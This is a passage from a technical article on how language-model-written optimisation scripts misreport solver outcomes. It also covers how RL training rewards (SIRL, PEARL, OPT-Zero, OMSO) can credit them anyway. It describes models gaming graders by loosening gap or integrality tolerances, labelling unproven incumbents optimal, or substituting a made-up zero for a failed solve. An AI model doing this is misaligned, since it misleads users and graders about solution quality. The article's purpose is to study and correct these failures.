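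| Limit | Gurobi | CPLEX | SCIP | HiGHS | Is there a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | TIME_LIMIT | CPXMIP_TIME_LIM_FEAS or CPXMIP_TIME_LIM_INFEAS | SCIP_STATUS_TIMELIMIT | kTimeLimit | Not always |
| Nodes | NODE_LIMIT | CPXMIP_NODE_LIM_FEAS or CPXMIP_NODE_LIM_INFEAS | SCIP_STATUS_NODELIMIT | Probably kSolutionLimit | Not always |
| Solutions | SOLUTION_LIMIT | CPXMIP_SOL_LIM | SCIP_STATUS_SOLLIMIT | Probably kSolutionLimit | Yes |

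The HiGHS entries are uncertain because its documentation doesn't match each limit to a status. There is no node-limit status, and the documentation describes kSolutionLimit as a limit on the number of linear programs solved. If a node limit produces kSolutionLimit, the name is misleading, since the solver may have no solution. HiGHS has a separate solution status, with values for none, infeasible and feasible, that shows whether a solution exists and whether it is feasible.

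When CPLEX stops at a limit, its status code ends in _FEAS if the solver has an incumbent and _INFEAS if it doesn't. The _INFEAS suffix is easy to misread as a finding that the problem is infeasible. A script that searches the status for "INFEAS" and prints "infeasible" would misreport a feasible problem if the time limit was too short for the solver to find a solution.

In *Does the status code SUBOPTIMAL in gurobi mean IloAlgorithm::Status::Feasible in cplex?*, the user szx (2015) asked whether a Gurobi run that finds a solution before reaching a limit returns SUBOPTIMAL. It returns TIME_LIMIT, because each run gets exactly one status code. The script should therefore read the attribute SolCount to see whether any solutions exist.

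Gurobi has two memory limits. SoftMemLimit ends the run with the status MEM_LIMIT and keeps the incumbent. If the run exceeds MemLimit instead, it fails with an error and the script can't retrieve any solution.

None of these limits is suspicious in itself. If a grader kills scripts that run for more than ten minutes, a script that gives the solver nine minutes can still print the best solution found. Gurobi cautions that the solver may run well past a limit before checking it, so some margin is sensible.

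### Target values and cutoffs

A script can also tell the solver to stop once the objective or the bound reaches a chosen value. In Gurobi, BestObjStop ends the search when the solver finds a solution at least as good as a given value, and BestBdStop ends it when the bound reaches a given value. The status for both is USER_OBJ_LIMIT. With BestObjStop at 105, the search in the example would stop at the same solution as with a 5% gap, but the status would be USER_OBJ_LIMIT instead of OPTIMAL.

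A run that stops at its BestObjStop target always has a solution, but one that stops at its BestBdStop target may not, because the bound can reach the target before the solver finds any feasible solution. Gurobi's interface to the modelling language AMPL has a separate code, 104, for stopping at a target "with no solution available". Gurobi recommends adding a small margin to either target, because rounding might otherwise prevent the solver from detecting that the target has been reached.

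HiGHS has a similar setting, objective_target, and a matching status, kObjectiveTarget. According to IBM's undated support note *Setting an absolute bound stopping criterion for MIP*, CPLEX has no parameter for stopping at a given objective value, so the user has to write a callback. This is a function that CPLEX calls during the search and that can end the search.

Gurobi's Cutoff resembles a target, but it makes the solver ignore solutions worse than a given value. If the optimum is at least as good as the cutoff, the solver returns it as usual; otherwise it returns no solution and the status CUTOFF. For the depot problem, a cutoff of 500 would produce CUTOFF, because the only workable plan costs 1000. A script that treated the missing solution as infeasibility would again be wrong.

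### Reporting the gap beside the status

Suppose two scripts solve a minimisation problem whose optimum is 101. The first sets a 5% gap and stops with an incumbent of 105, a bound of 100 and the status OPTIMAL. The second keeps the default gap but runs out of time with an incumbent of 101, a bound of 100.9 and the status TIME_LIMIT.

The second script has the better answer and the stronger proof, with a gap of 0.1% compared with 4.8%. Anyone who judged the two by status alone would still choose the first, and it would also look better to a user who saw only "Optimal cost: 105" and "Time limit reached, cost: 101".

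If the code prints the incumbent and the bound beside the status, the reader can calculate the gap with any of the formulas and notice when a large constant has made it look small. It also helps to print the gap setting, because it explains why the solver stopped. PLEXOS's manual shows how easily this setting can be confused with a measure of optimality. It describes the relative gap as the point at which to declare a solution optimal, then adds in brackets that "this is not a measure of optimality".

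A dispatcher who asked for a plan within 5% of the best can use the result "cost 105, and no plan costs less than 100". If the task asks for the minimum cost, 105 is wrong whatever status the solver returns, although a grader that allows a 5% error in the objective would accept it.

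## How generated scripts misreport the solver's result

After the solver stops, the script has to read the result and print an answer. This step can go wrong even if every setting is at its default and the solver has solved the right problem.

Li, Guo and colleagues classify such mistakes in Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, which presents what they believe is the first detailed taxonomy of errors in model-written optimisation work. It has 83 types in four families: objective, variables, constraints and implementation. The implementation family has 16 types, for cases where the mathematical model is right or nearly right but the code departs from it. Three of them matter here:

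- **Incorrect big-M or numerical option in code.** The script uses a big-M constant of the wrong size, or a numerical option that changes how the solver enforces the model. A loosened integrality tolerance fits this definition, although the worked example is a big-M.
- **Misreported objective value.** The solver may have solved the intended problem, but the script prints a value that is out of date, has the wrong sign or comes from the wrong object.
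- **Stale result object or wrong post-processing.** The script reads its answer from an earlier run, or spoils a correct answer afterwards, for example by rounding it inappropriately.

None of the 16 types is a false claim of optimality. A script that prints "optimal" after the solver hits its time limit may have the right variables and the solver's actual objective value, so it doesn't clearly fit any of them.

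The taxonomy also doesn't show how often models make these mistakes. The experts labelled 6,292 model-written answers only by whether each contained an error and which families its errors belonged to. Li and colleagues explain that real answers often contain overlapping errors, so labelling every type would have cost much more and been less reliable. Their "implementation" label therefore covers both stale results and missing constraints. The code examples that follow are invented to show how each failure works, not how often it occurs.

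### Printing "optimal" without checking

The simplest failure takes two lines in Gurobi's Python interface:

```python
m.optimize()
print("Optimal cost:", m.ObjVal)
```

ObjVal is the incumbent's cost, whatever made the solver stop. The correction is to read the status first:

```python
m.optimize()
if m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
    print("Optimal within tolerances, cost:", m.ObjVal)
else:
    print("Not proved optimal, status:", m.Status)
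```

If the problem is infeasible, the first version crashes, because Gurobi raises an error when a script asks for an objective value that doesn't exist. The crash at least prevents a false answer. Some scripts rely on this kind of behaviour and treat any available number as the optimum:

```python
prob.solve()
cost = pulp.value(prob.objective)
if cost is not None:
    print("Optimal cost:", cost)
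```

This script uses PuLP, a Python modelling library that passes problems to a choice of solvers, including the open-source MIP solver CBC. In PuLP 2.7.0, the CBC interface first sets every variable to 0, then overwrites the zeros with any values in CBC's solution file, even those that CBC marks as belonging to an infeasible solution. If demand at the depot were 150 units, more than the depot can handle, no plan would exist, but the script would still report a cost and label it optimal. The fix is again to test the status before reading the cost, though in PuLP it matters which status the script tests.

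### Reading the incumbent after a time limit

A more careful script checks that a solution exists:

```python
m.Params.TimeLimit = 600
m.optimize()
if m.SolCount > 0:
    print("Minimum cost:", m.ObjVal)
```

The solution is real, but the word "minimum" has no proof behind it. A log that a Gurobi user posted in *Unable to find optimal solution for some instances* shows how much this can matter. After 600 seconds the solver had an incumbent of 851 and a bound of 619, a gap of 27%. The script above would print "Minimum cost: 851", when the true minimum could be anywhere between 619 and 851. A corrected version keeps the three possible outcomes apart:

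```python
if m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
    print("Minimum cost, within tolerances:", m.ObjVal)
elif m.SolCount > 0:
    print("Best cost found:", m.ObjVal, "lower bound:", m.ObjBound)
else:
    print("No solution available, status:", m.Status)
```

Occasionally the solver itself returns the wrong solution. SAS's *Problem Note 70740* describes a bug in one of the company's optimisation tools that causes this when the solver reaches its time limit. A script can guard against it by recalculating the objective value from the returned variable values and comparing it with the value the solver reports.

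### How PuLP labels a time-limited solution

Many generated scripts call a solver through a modelling library, which translates each solver's statuses into the library's own shorter list. This translation can discard the information the script needs.

PuLP 2.7.0 labels a solution from CBC "Optimal" even when CBC stopped at its time limit. If CBC runs out of time with an incumbent of 105, the first line of its solution file is "Stopped on time - objective value 105". PuLP first sets the status to "Not Solved" because of the word "Stopped", then changes it to "Optimal" because the fifth item on the line, counting the dash, is "objective".

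A second field, sol_status, preserves the difference. PuLP's *constants.py* gives it separate values for "Optimal Solution Found" and "Solution Found", and the run that stopped at 105 gets the latter. The usual test therefore passes when it shouldn't:

```python
if pulp.LpStatus[prob.status] == "Optimal":
    print("Optimal cost:", pulp.value(prob.objective))
```

The corrected test uses the second field:

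```python
if prob.sol_status == pulp.LpSolutionOptimal:
    print("Optimal cost:", pulp.value(prob.objective))
elif prob.sol_status == pulp.LpSolutionIntegerFeasible:
    print("Best cost found, not proved optimal:",
          pulp.value(prob.objective))
else:
    print("No usable solution")
```

The first version does check the status, in the way shown in PuLP's introduction, so a reviewer could easily approve it.

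The label came from a compromise. Kurian (2017), in *Not solved because of time limit*, asked how to tell whether a run marked "Not Solved" had found a solution. Franco Peschiera traced the problem to PuLP reading only the first word of CBC's file. Stuart Mitchell, PuLP's maintainer, replied that he had avoided adding new statuses because they would break existing code. Another user, Sam Mathew, showed the same confusion between feasible and optimal solutions when later praising Peschiera's modified version because "now I get an optimal solution" whenever a feasible one exists.

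*solution_status*, the documentation for an R package that calls CBC, lists "timelimit" and "optimal" as different results, so CBC itself doesn't cause the ambiguity.

PuLP has changed a good deal since version 2.7.0, so a script written for one version may need a different status check in another. The April 2026 edition of *pulp.apis*, from COIN-OR, the open-source project behind both PuLP and CBC, still lists sol_status among the results the CBC interface reads. But in PuLP 4.3.1, solve() returns an object with a status_str attribute instead of a plain number.

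### Other merged and confusing statuses

PuLP's label also depends on the solver behind it. An incumbent without a proof of optimality can receive three different statuses:

| Solver called by PuLP | PuLP status for an unproven incumbent |
|---|---|
| CBC, after a time limit | Optimal |
| SCIP, after a time limit | Not Solved |
| Xpress, another commercial solver | Undefined |

The Xpress entry comes from the status table in PuLP's source code, and the SCIP entry comes from COIN-OR's documentation. With SCIP, a script can make the opposite error and discard a good plan, because PuLP pairs "Not Solved" with "No Solution Exists" when an interface doesn't supply a separate solution status.

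PuLP also translates SCIP's "gap limit reached" as "Optimal". Of the four solvers, only SCIP's status normally showed that the gap setting had been changed, and a script that calls SCIP through PuLP loses that warning.

Some translations are wrong. A test in PuLP's code expects two of its solver interfaces to return "Optimal" for an unbounded problem, one whose objective can improve without limit. A comment beside the test calls one of these interfaces "just plain wrong".

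Scripts that compare statuses by number run into another problem, because the same number has different meanings:

| Number | PuLP status | OR-Tools linear solver | CBC's own status() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not Solved | OPTIMAL | Finished, including when the problem is infeasible |
| 1 | Optimal | FEASIBLE | Stopped by the user |
| 2 | Not used | INFEASIBLE | Ran into difficulties |

*Overview of status codes per solver* (Hoogeveen, 2019) lists the status codes of OR-Tools, Google's optimisation library. Status 1 means optimal in PuLP but FEASIBLE in OR-Tools, so a model that carries the PuLP test `status == 1` into an OR-Tools script would reject every proven optimum and accept only unproven solutions. This mistake could easily come up, because source comments quoted in *or-tools ResultStatus Question* describe FEASIBLE as a frequent result for mixed-integer programs with a time limit.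 Comparing the status with a named constant such as `pywraplp.Solver.OPTIMAL` avoids the mistake.

Searching the status text for "optimal" is no safer, because the word also appears in Gurobi's SUBOPTIMAL and in CPLEX's CPX_STAT_OPTIMAL_INFEAS, which IBM lists separately from a plain optimum. CVXPY, a Python library mainly for convex problems, has a status called "optimal_inaccurate". Barnes (2021), in *Timeout Indicator*, found that CVXPY with CBC returned either this status or "unbounded" when the solver ran out of time on problems he knew to be solvable. Steven Diamond replied that CVXPY had a status for user limits, but that the CBC interface didn't yet use it.

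Other libraries separate the cases more clearly. SciPy's milp function returns 0 for an optimal solution and 1 for an iteration or time limit. JuMP has one function for why the solver stopped and another for whether it returned a feasible point. Pyomo's *SolutionStatus* distinguishes "feasible" from "optimal", and defines the latter as satisfying "the solver's optimality criteria". An earlier version defined "optimal" as a solution where the objective reaches its maximum or minimum. The newer definition is more accurate, since a script can loosen the criteria.

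A script can also report a successful solve when only the call succeeded. According to FICO's *MPS/LP Problems*, one of the company's services for running Xpress returns "OK" whatever the outcome of the search. The script has to read a separate exit code, where 2 means optimal and 6 means unfinished.

### Replacing an error with a number

Generated code often wraps risky calls in an error handler. The handler becomes a problem when it supplies an answer:

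```python
try:
    prob.solve(pulp.PULP_CBC_CMD(timeLimit=60))
    cost = pulp.value(prob.objective)
except Exception:
    cost = 0
print("Optimal cost:", cost)
```

If the solver fails to run, this script prints "Optimal cost: 0". The corrected version reports the failure and stops:

```python
try:
    prob.solve(pulp.PULP_CBC_CMD(timeLimit=60))
except Exception as err:
    print("No result, the solver call failed:", err)
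    raise
```

Such failures have ordinary causes. PuLP used to include a copy of CBC, which scripts called through PULP_CBC_CMD. The project's introduction page, COIN-OR's *pulp*, now says that both are gone, so a script in the older style fails on a new installation before it solves anything. Models may well keep writing in the older style. Gurobi notes that most of the training data for current language models uses earlier versions of its Python interface, and the same is probably true of PuLP.

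An error handler can discard a correct answer. Montagné (2020) reported in *Unknown status returned by CPLEX* that PuLP raised an error when CPLEX returned the status "integer optimal solution", apparently because PuLP's list of CPLEX statuses didn't include that wording. With the handler above, the script would have printed 0 even though CPLEX had found the optimum.

A fallback plan can still be useful. A dispatcher whose solver licence has expired may prefer a plan from a simple rule to no plan, provided the script identifies the plan's source and doesn't label it optimal.

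### Reading from an earlier run

Scripts that solve several versions of a problem can print the result of the wrong one. Suppose a script tries the depot with capacities of 100, 50 and 5, with demand still at 9 units:

```python
for capacity in [100, 50, 5]:
    m = build_depot(capacity)
    m.optimize()
    if m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
        solved = m
print("Optimal cost at capacity", capacity, "is", solved.ObjVal)
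```

The last version is infeasible, so `solved` still refers to the depot with a capacity of 50. The script prints a cost of 1000 for a capacity of 5, at which no plan exists. It did check each status, but the label and the cost come from different runs. Storing each result with its own input solves the problem:

```python
costs = {}
for capacity in [100, 50, 5]:
    m = build_depot(capacity)
    m.optimize()
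    costs[capacity] = m.ObjVal if m.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL else None
print(costs)
```

Li and colleagues give the example of rolling-horizon planning, in which a script repeatedly rebuilds and solves a model as time moves forward. If the script reads the previous model object, it prints yesterday's plan as today's.

The solver's log is also most likely to be missing in these loops. Gurobi recommends asking the language model to turn logging off when a script solves many models, because the output uses up tokens. This is sensible, but it leaves the script's own print statements as the only record of which run produced which answer.

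### Rounding after the solve

Solvers often return values such as 0.9999998 for a whole-number variable, so rounding is normal and usually harmless. The risk lies in changing the plan without rechecking it:

```python
y_plan = round(y.X)
print("Open depot:", y_plan, "cost:", m.ObjVal)
```

For the depot solution with y = 0.09, this script prints "Open depot: 0 cost: 90.0", which combines an unworkable plan with the cost of a different one. The corrected version recalculates both the cost and the constraints from the rounded plan:

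```python
x_plan, y_plan = x.X, round(y.X)
cost = 1000 * y_plan
valid = (x_plan >= 9 - 1e-6) and (x_plan <= 100 * y_plan + 1e-6)
print("Open depot:", y_plan, "cost:", cost, "valid:", valid)
```

The script prints a cost of 0 and "valid: False". It should then withhold the plan, or fix y at another whole number and solve again for x.

Rounding can also hide a wrong variable type. Li and colleagues describe code that declares the number of lorry trips as continuous and gets 2.4. Rounding that down to 2 makes the output look right but may leave part of the load behind. If the script rounds up to 3, the trips can carry everything, but the printed cost is too low unless the script recalculates it, and another plan might be cheaper.

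Gurobi's *Testing*, a guide for people who use language models to write optimisation code, suggests asking the model to write a feasibility check. The check has to run on the values the script reports, after any rounding.

### A minimal honest report

Six pieces of information are enough to prevent most of these misreadings: the solver status, the incumbent, the bound, the gap, any settings that differ from their defaults, and the largest violation. For a MIP in Gurobi, the code is short:

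```python
print("Status:", m.Status)
for name in ["MIPGap", "MIPGapAbs", "FeasibilityTol",
             "IntFeasTol", "TimeLimit"]:
    info = m.getParamInfo(name)
    if info[2] != info[5]:
        print("Changed:", name, "=", info[2], "default:", info[5])
if m.SolCount > 0:
    print("Incumbent:", m.ObjVal)
    print("Bound:", m.ObjBound)
    print("Relative gap:", m.MIPGap)
    print("Largest violation:",
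          max(m.ConstrVio, m.BoundVio, m.IntVio))
```

This list of settings is incomplete, since other parameters can also change the result. The last line takes the largest of three measurements: how far the solution violates a constraint, how far it violates a variable's limits, and how far a whole-number variable is from a whole number.

Two earlier examples show why the report needs all six:

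| | Search that stopped at 105 | Depot with an integrality tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | OPTIMAL | OPTIMAL |
| Incumbent | 105 | 90 |
| Bound | 100 | 90 |
| Relative gap | 4.8% | 0 |
| Changed setting | MIPGap = 0.05 | IntFeasTol = 0.1 |
| Largest violation | 0 | 0.09 |

The first problem shows up in the gap and the second in the violation. In both cases, the solver still returned OPTIMAL because the setting had been changed.

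Some libraries don't expose everything the solver reports. For example, PuLP 2.7.0's CBC interface reads variable values and a status from the solution file but no bound, so a script has to get the bound from CBC's log or report it as unknown.

The violation line also covers only the constraints the script gave the solver. For the earlier depot script that declared y as continuous, the report would show a cost of 90 with no gap, no changed settings and no violation.

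## What current graders reward and what is known about model behaviour

If a script printed the short report described above, a grader could detect most of the failures covered so far. But the graders used to train models usually only run the script and compare one objective value with a reference optimum, a method known as objective matching. Whether a script with a loosened setting can earn credit depends on how large an error the grader accepts, how long it lets the script run and whether it checks the solver's status.

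### Four training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts each task several times and a grader gives every attempt a score, called the reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce output like its high-scoring attempts. Four recent systems train models to write optimisation scripts this way: SIRL, by Chen and colleagues; PEARL, from the paper *PEARL*; OMSO, from *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*; and OPT-Zero, from *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026). In OPT-Zero, a single model invents the practice problems and learns to solve them.

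| System | What the grader runs | Value it reads | Largest error that earns full marks | Does the solver's status count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL | The script | The script's objective value | 0.01 | No |
| PEARL | The script, with a probe added | A Pyomo objective value or Gurobi's incumbent | 0.001 | No |
| OPT-Zero | The script and, separately, the model's written formulation | An objective value from each | 1% of the reference, or 0.00001 if that is larger | For the written formulation |
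| OMSO | The script | The script's objective value | 0.0001, absolute or relative | Yes, it must be optimal |

None of the four reward formulas accounts for the solver's settings or tests the returned variable values against the constraints. *PEARL* calls objective agreement "a practical proxy, not a certificate of semantic correctness". Under its rule, a Gurobi run that reaches its time limit earns full marks if the incumbent's objective value is within 0.001 of the reference.

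PEARL's model can run draft scripts and read their output before it submits a final one. The grader compares the objective value with the reference only after submission and doesn't show the model the result. The model therefore can't tune a tolerance to match the reference within a single task, but it can learn across tasks which habits tend to score well.

OPT-Zero's grader has one part that the script's settings can't affect. The model writes down its variables, objective and constraints as well as its code, and the grader rebuilds this formulation and solves it with its own solver. If a script raised the integrality tolerance to get a depot for 90, the written formulation would still give 1000. The script's answer counts towards a separate part of the score.

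OMSO's status check is the strictest of the four, but how much it proves depends on where the grader gets the status. The grader collects both the script's printed output and the solver's logs. The task prompt tells the script to print a fixed phrase with the value if it has an optimal solution, and "No Best Solution" otherwise. If the grader reads the status from that phrase, the check depends on the script having tested the solver's status correctly. Taking the status directly from the solver would be more reliable, but Gurobi also returns OPTIMAL when it stops at a 5% gap.

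### Credit for a wrong number

Some reward functions also give credit for code that merely runs. In SIRL's first training stage, a response earns 0.5 for the right format, 1 for executable code and 2 for the right answer. A correctly formatted response whose script runs but gives a wrong answer therefore gets 1.5 out of 3.5, compared with 0.5 if the script crashes.

The earlier script that prints "Optimal cost: 0" when the solver fails still finishes normally, so it would earn the execution mark under SIRL's published rule. The corrected version would not, because it raises the error again.

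OPT-Zero has a similar incentive. A script that runs and produces any objective value gets a code score of at least 1 − w, where w is the weight on matching the reference, while one that fails to run gets 0.1. If w is 0.8, printing a made-up zero instead of failing would raise the code score from 0.1 to 0.2. PEARL and OMSO give no marks for a wrong number beyond those for format, so the error handler would not raise the score there.

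Partial credit is useful because a model that rarely answers correctly learns little from a grader that rewards only correct answers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced their graded score with 1 for a correct response and 0 for everything else, average accuracy over six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 68.0%. But that change removed every kind of partial credit at once, so the drop doesn't show that rewarding an arbitrary number helps.

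SIRL's second stage adds a bonus if the answer is right and the formulation uses a more advanced technique, such as binary variables or a big-M constant. The grader detects these techniques in an LP file, a text version of the problem that the solver received. An LP file contains the variables, constraints and objective but not settings such as MIPGap, so the grader wouldn't find a loosened tolerance there. It could find a badly chosen big-M constant, but the published rule checks only whether the technique is present. A script with a constant of 1,000,000 could therefore earn the bonus on any task where the constant didn't make the answer wrong.

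### When a wrong answer passes and an honest one fails

Objective matching can give full marks to a script whose plan isn't the cheapest. Suppose the minimum cost is 101 and the grader allows an error of 1%, as OPT-Zero does in training. A script sets the relative gap to 1%, and Gurobi finds a plan that costs 102 when its bound is 101. The gap is 1/102, or 0.98%, so Gurobi stops and returns OPTIMAL. The grader accepts the answer because it is only 1 too high and the allowed error is 1.01.

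Suppose the minimum is 1,000,000 and the script keeps the usual default gap of 0.0001. The solver can stop with an incumbent of 1,000,050 and a bound of 1,000,000, because that gap is about half of what the default permits. The formulation is right and the script reports the result honestly. But when Chen and colleagues test their trained model, they allow a relative error of less than one millionth, which here means an error below 1, so the script fails because its answer is off by 50.

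As shown earlier, a gap setting of ε in Gurobi allows an answer up to z*/(1 − ε), where z* is the true optimum. To be certain of passing a grader with a relative threshold of τ, a script needs

ε ≤ τ/(1 + τ)

At worst, a 1% threshold allows a gap of about 0.99%, and a threshold of one millionth allows a gap of just under one millionth, or a hundredth of the usual default. The answer is often much better than the setting requires.

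The systems don't use the same thresholds in training and in testing. Writing y for the reported value and y* for the reference, the tests are:

- SIRL: |y − y*| / |y*| < 10⁻⁶
- PEARL: |y − y*| / (|y*| + 1) < 10⁻⁶
- OMSO: |y − y*| ≤ 0.05 or |y − y*| / |y*| ≤ 0.05

The extra 1 in PEARL's formula prevents division by zero when the optimum is 0. OMSO's threshold is surprisingly loose, at 500 times the 0.0001 used in training. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* takes this threshold from earlier work.

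An example in the same paper shows how a 5% threshold can accept a wrong answer. A golf course must carry at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart holds four guests and a pull cart holds one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The answer is 29 carts. If a script forgets to require whole numbers, the solver returns 28.57, which is an impossible number of carts but would pass the test because it is only 1.5% too low.

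The next table applies the thresholds to this answer and five others. The depot and four-machine costs come from solutions in which a set-up variable is not a whole number.

| Answer | Reported | Reference | Error | SIRL and PEARL, training and test | OMSO training | OPT-Zero training | OMSO test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot 9% open | 90 | 1000 | 91% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Search stopped at a 5% gap | 105 | 101 | 4.0% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
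| Golf carts not whole | 28.57 | 29 | 1.5% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Search stopped at a 1% gap | 102 | 101 | 0.99% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Four machines, part of a set-up fee unpaid | 36,889 | 37,000 | 0.3% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Default gap | 1,000,050 | 1,000,000 | 0.005% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Only the last answer here comes from a script with a correct formulation and default settings, and the strictest graders reject it along with the rest. The loosest grader accepts every answer except the depot one. No threshold in the table separates answers like the last one from those produced with loosened tolerances, because both kinds can have errors of the same size.

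A loose threshold does more damage in training than in testing because it not only inflates the reported accuracy but also reinforces whatever produced the wrong answers it accepts. OPT-Zero's 1% training threshold is therefore more concerning than OMSO's 5% test threshold, even though it accepts fewer wrong answers.

SIRL and PEARL use absolute thresholds in training, so their strictness depends on units. If the depot task stated costs in millions, the right answer would be 0.001 and the wrong one 0.00009. The difference is 0.00091, so both training rewards would accept the wrong answer. But PEARL's training limit of 0.001 is stricter than its own test once the reference exceeds 999, and SIRL's limit of 0.01 is stricter than its test above 10,000.

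For most objectives of ordinary size, the SIRL and PEARL rewards discourage a loose gap whenever it changes the answer. At an objective value of 100, Gurobi's default gap already permits an error of about 0.01, the most SIRL allows. When the objective value is larger, a model trained with either reward could score better by tightening the gap than by keeping the default.

### How a time limit can favour a loose gap

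Even a strict grader can give a model a reason to loosen the gap, because it has to limit how long scripts run. OMSO stops a script after 10 seconds and OPT-Zero after 60, while PEARL limits Python runs in training to 120 seconds.

Suppose a solver can find the best plan for a large MIP in three seconds but needs ten minutes to prove that nothing is cheaper. Three Gurobi scripts contain the same correct formulation:

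| Script | What happens | OMSO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | The grader stops the script before it prints anything | No credit | No credit |
| Time limit of 8 seconds | The solver stops with the best plan and the status TIME_LIMIT | No credit | Full credit |
| Gap of 5% | The solver stops with the best plan and the status OPTIMAL after 4 seconds | Full credit | Full credit |

OMSO requires an optimal status so that it rewards only solutions the solver reports as finished. In this case, the rule favours the script that changed the meaning of "optimal" by loosening the tolerance over the one that reports running out of time, although neither has proved that its plan is the cheapest. PEARL's rule treats the two scripts alike, but only by ignoring the status altogether.

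PEARL's training method shows how such a line could become a habit. The model makes eight attempts at each problem. The system then converts each attempt's reward R into an advantage,

A = (R − μ) / s

where μ is the average reward for the eight attempts and s is their standard deviation. (The full formula has a tiny extra constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose seven attempts use the default gap and run out of time, while one sets a 5% gap and matches the reference. If all eight earn the same marks for format, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 2.5 and the others about −0.35. Training applies that 2.5 to every piece of text the model wrote in the successful attempt, including the line that set the gap.

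On an easy problem, all eight attempts may succeed whether or not they contain the line. Their advantages are then zero, so training on that problem neither strengthens nor weakens the habit. Training would weaken the habit only on problems where the loose gap leads to a wrong answer.

A penalty for unusual code could also slow the spread of looser settings. SIRL's training lowers the reward when the formulation or code departs from what a reference version of the model would have written. PEARL switches this penalty off in its main runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the share of scripts that ran and returned a valid result fell from 88.1% to 72.5% on OptMATH, a benchmark of harder problems. So the code does drift without the penalty, but the drift they describe is towards faulty code rather than looser settings. For example, the four-machine script crashed because it compared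 a Gurobi variable with zero.

OMSO's training curves give some idea of how fast a rewarded feature can spread. Marks for format rose quickly and levelled off, while marks for correct answers rose gradually. One line of code that sets the solver's gap tolerance is about as easy to learn as a format. But that line helps only when the solver finds the right answer quickly and is slow to prove it optimal, whereas the format earns marks on every task.

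Such problems are probably rare in current benchmarks. Of the 1,401 problems Chen and colleagues test on, 897 come from NL4OPT, which consists mainly of linear programs, or MAMO EasyLP, which they describe as high-school level. The gap setting has no effect on a linear program and little effect on a MIP that takes a fraction of a second to solve. The incentive would matter more if training moved to industrial-size problems.

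### Where the reference comes from

Objective matching also depends on the reference optimum being right. Chen and colleagues found errors in the benchmarks they used and corrected questions and answers, mainly in NL4OPT and IndustryOR. *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* reports corrections to several travelling-salesman problems in MAMO ComplexLP, another benchmark, because the original programs had produced wrong results.

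A reference can also be slightly wrong without such a mistake. OMSO's training references come from running existing programs, and a program that stops at the default gap may return an answer up to 0.01% too high. In the earlier example, the reference could be 1,000,050, and a script that found the true minimum of 1,000,000 would then fail a test with a threshold of one millionth.

SIRL's reference answers for training come from language models. A model writes a script for the same problem in each of ten roles, such as "optimization expert" or "Python engineer". The system runs all ten scripts and compares them on four features: the objective value, whether the problem is a minimisation or maximisation, the number of binary variables and the number of other integer variables. For each feature, it takes the square root of the number of scripts that agree with a given script, and the sum of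 the four results is that script's score. The objective value from the highest-scoring script becomes the reference.

Voting among scripts is more reliable when it uses variable types as well as objective values. On OptMATH, with five scripts per problem from a small model, voting by objective value alone gave the right answer 5.7% of the time, and adding the other three features raised this to 13.0%. A depot script that declared y as continuous would lose votes because it has no binary variable.

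But the vote doesn't compare solver settings. If most of the ten scripts used the same loose gap tolerance and stopped at the same early incumbent, that value could become the reference. Training would then reward other scripts that stopped early and penalise one that found the optimum. There is no sign that this has happened, but grading generated scripts against each other carries this risk. OPT-Zero avoids it by solving the written formulation with its own solver.

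### Matching answers from faulty models

Even with a correct reference value and a strict threshold, graders miss many errors. Li and colleagues measured this in 6,292 model-written answers labelled by their experts. For the model with the highest rate, 31.1% of the answers that matched the reference value still contained an error.

A faulty formulation can still produce the correct cost. A missing constraint makes no difference if the best plan satisfies it anyway. A script can write "at most two" where the task says "exactly two" and still get the right cost if the best plan uses two. In the depot problem with the constraint x ≤ 9y, a script that wrongly declares y as continuous still gets y = 1 and the correct cost of 1000. Each of these scripts may fail on different data.

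Li and colleagues built OptArgus, a system of language-model agents, to find such errors. It compares the task description, the mathematical formulation and the code. A coordinating agent selects which of four specialist agents should examine the case, with one each for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the implementation. If one specialist's finding depends on another's area, the coordinator triggers a further review. The system then merges the findings into a short list of suspected errors with the evidence for each.

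Besides these natural answers, the tests used 484 correct examples and 1,266 with errors that the researchers had inserted. Li and colleagues compared OptArgus with a single agent that received all three documents at once. OptArgus raised fewer false alarms on the correct examples, located the inserted errors more accurately and detected more of the natural errors.

The implementation specialist looks for misreported outputs and incompatible solver settings, so this kind of audit can in principle catch problems that objective matching misses. But the audit defines an error as a mismatch between the task, the formulation and the code. Raising the integrality tolerance to 0.1 is such a mismatch. A 5% optimality gap is a less obvious one because it leaves every constraint in place, so an auditor could reasonably conclude that the task, formulation and code agree.

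For the same reason, the 31.1% figure does not estimate how often models loosen settings. It mostly shows that a matching value is weak evidence that a script solves the right problem.

### What the error counts show about models

Two of the training papers examined how their models' errors changed. For OMSO, two mathematics graduate students classified 516 answers before and after training, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements:

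| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 51.55% | 63.37% |
| Constraint error | 18.02% | 16.09% |
| Objective error | 12.98% | 12.60% |
| Implementation error | 10.85% | 7.17% |
| Variable error | 6.59% | 0.78% |

Variable errors, which include forgetting to require whole numbers, almost disappeared, as one would expect with a strict threshold. A script that leaves out the requirement often gets a cost that differs from the reference by more than 0.01%, as with the golf carts, and so gets no reward for its answer. Leaving it out has the same effect as setting CPLEX's integrality tolerance to its maximum of 0.5, so the same reward should also discourage a very loose tolerance. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the threshold's effect, because no model was trained with a looser one.

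*PEARL* classifies only failures. Before training, 66.2% of them were scripts that crashed or otherwise failed to run. After training, that share fell to 14.3%, and the largest category, at 53.4%, was scripts that ran but returned the wrong objective value. There were fewer failures after training, so these shares don't mean that wrong values became more common overall.

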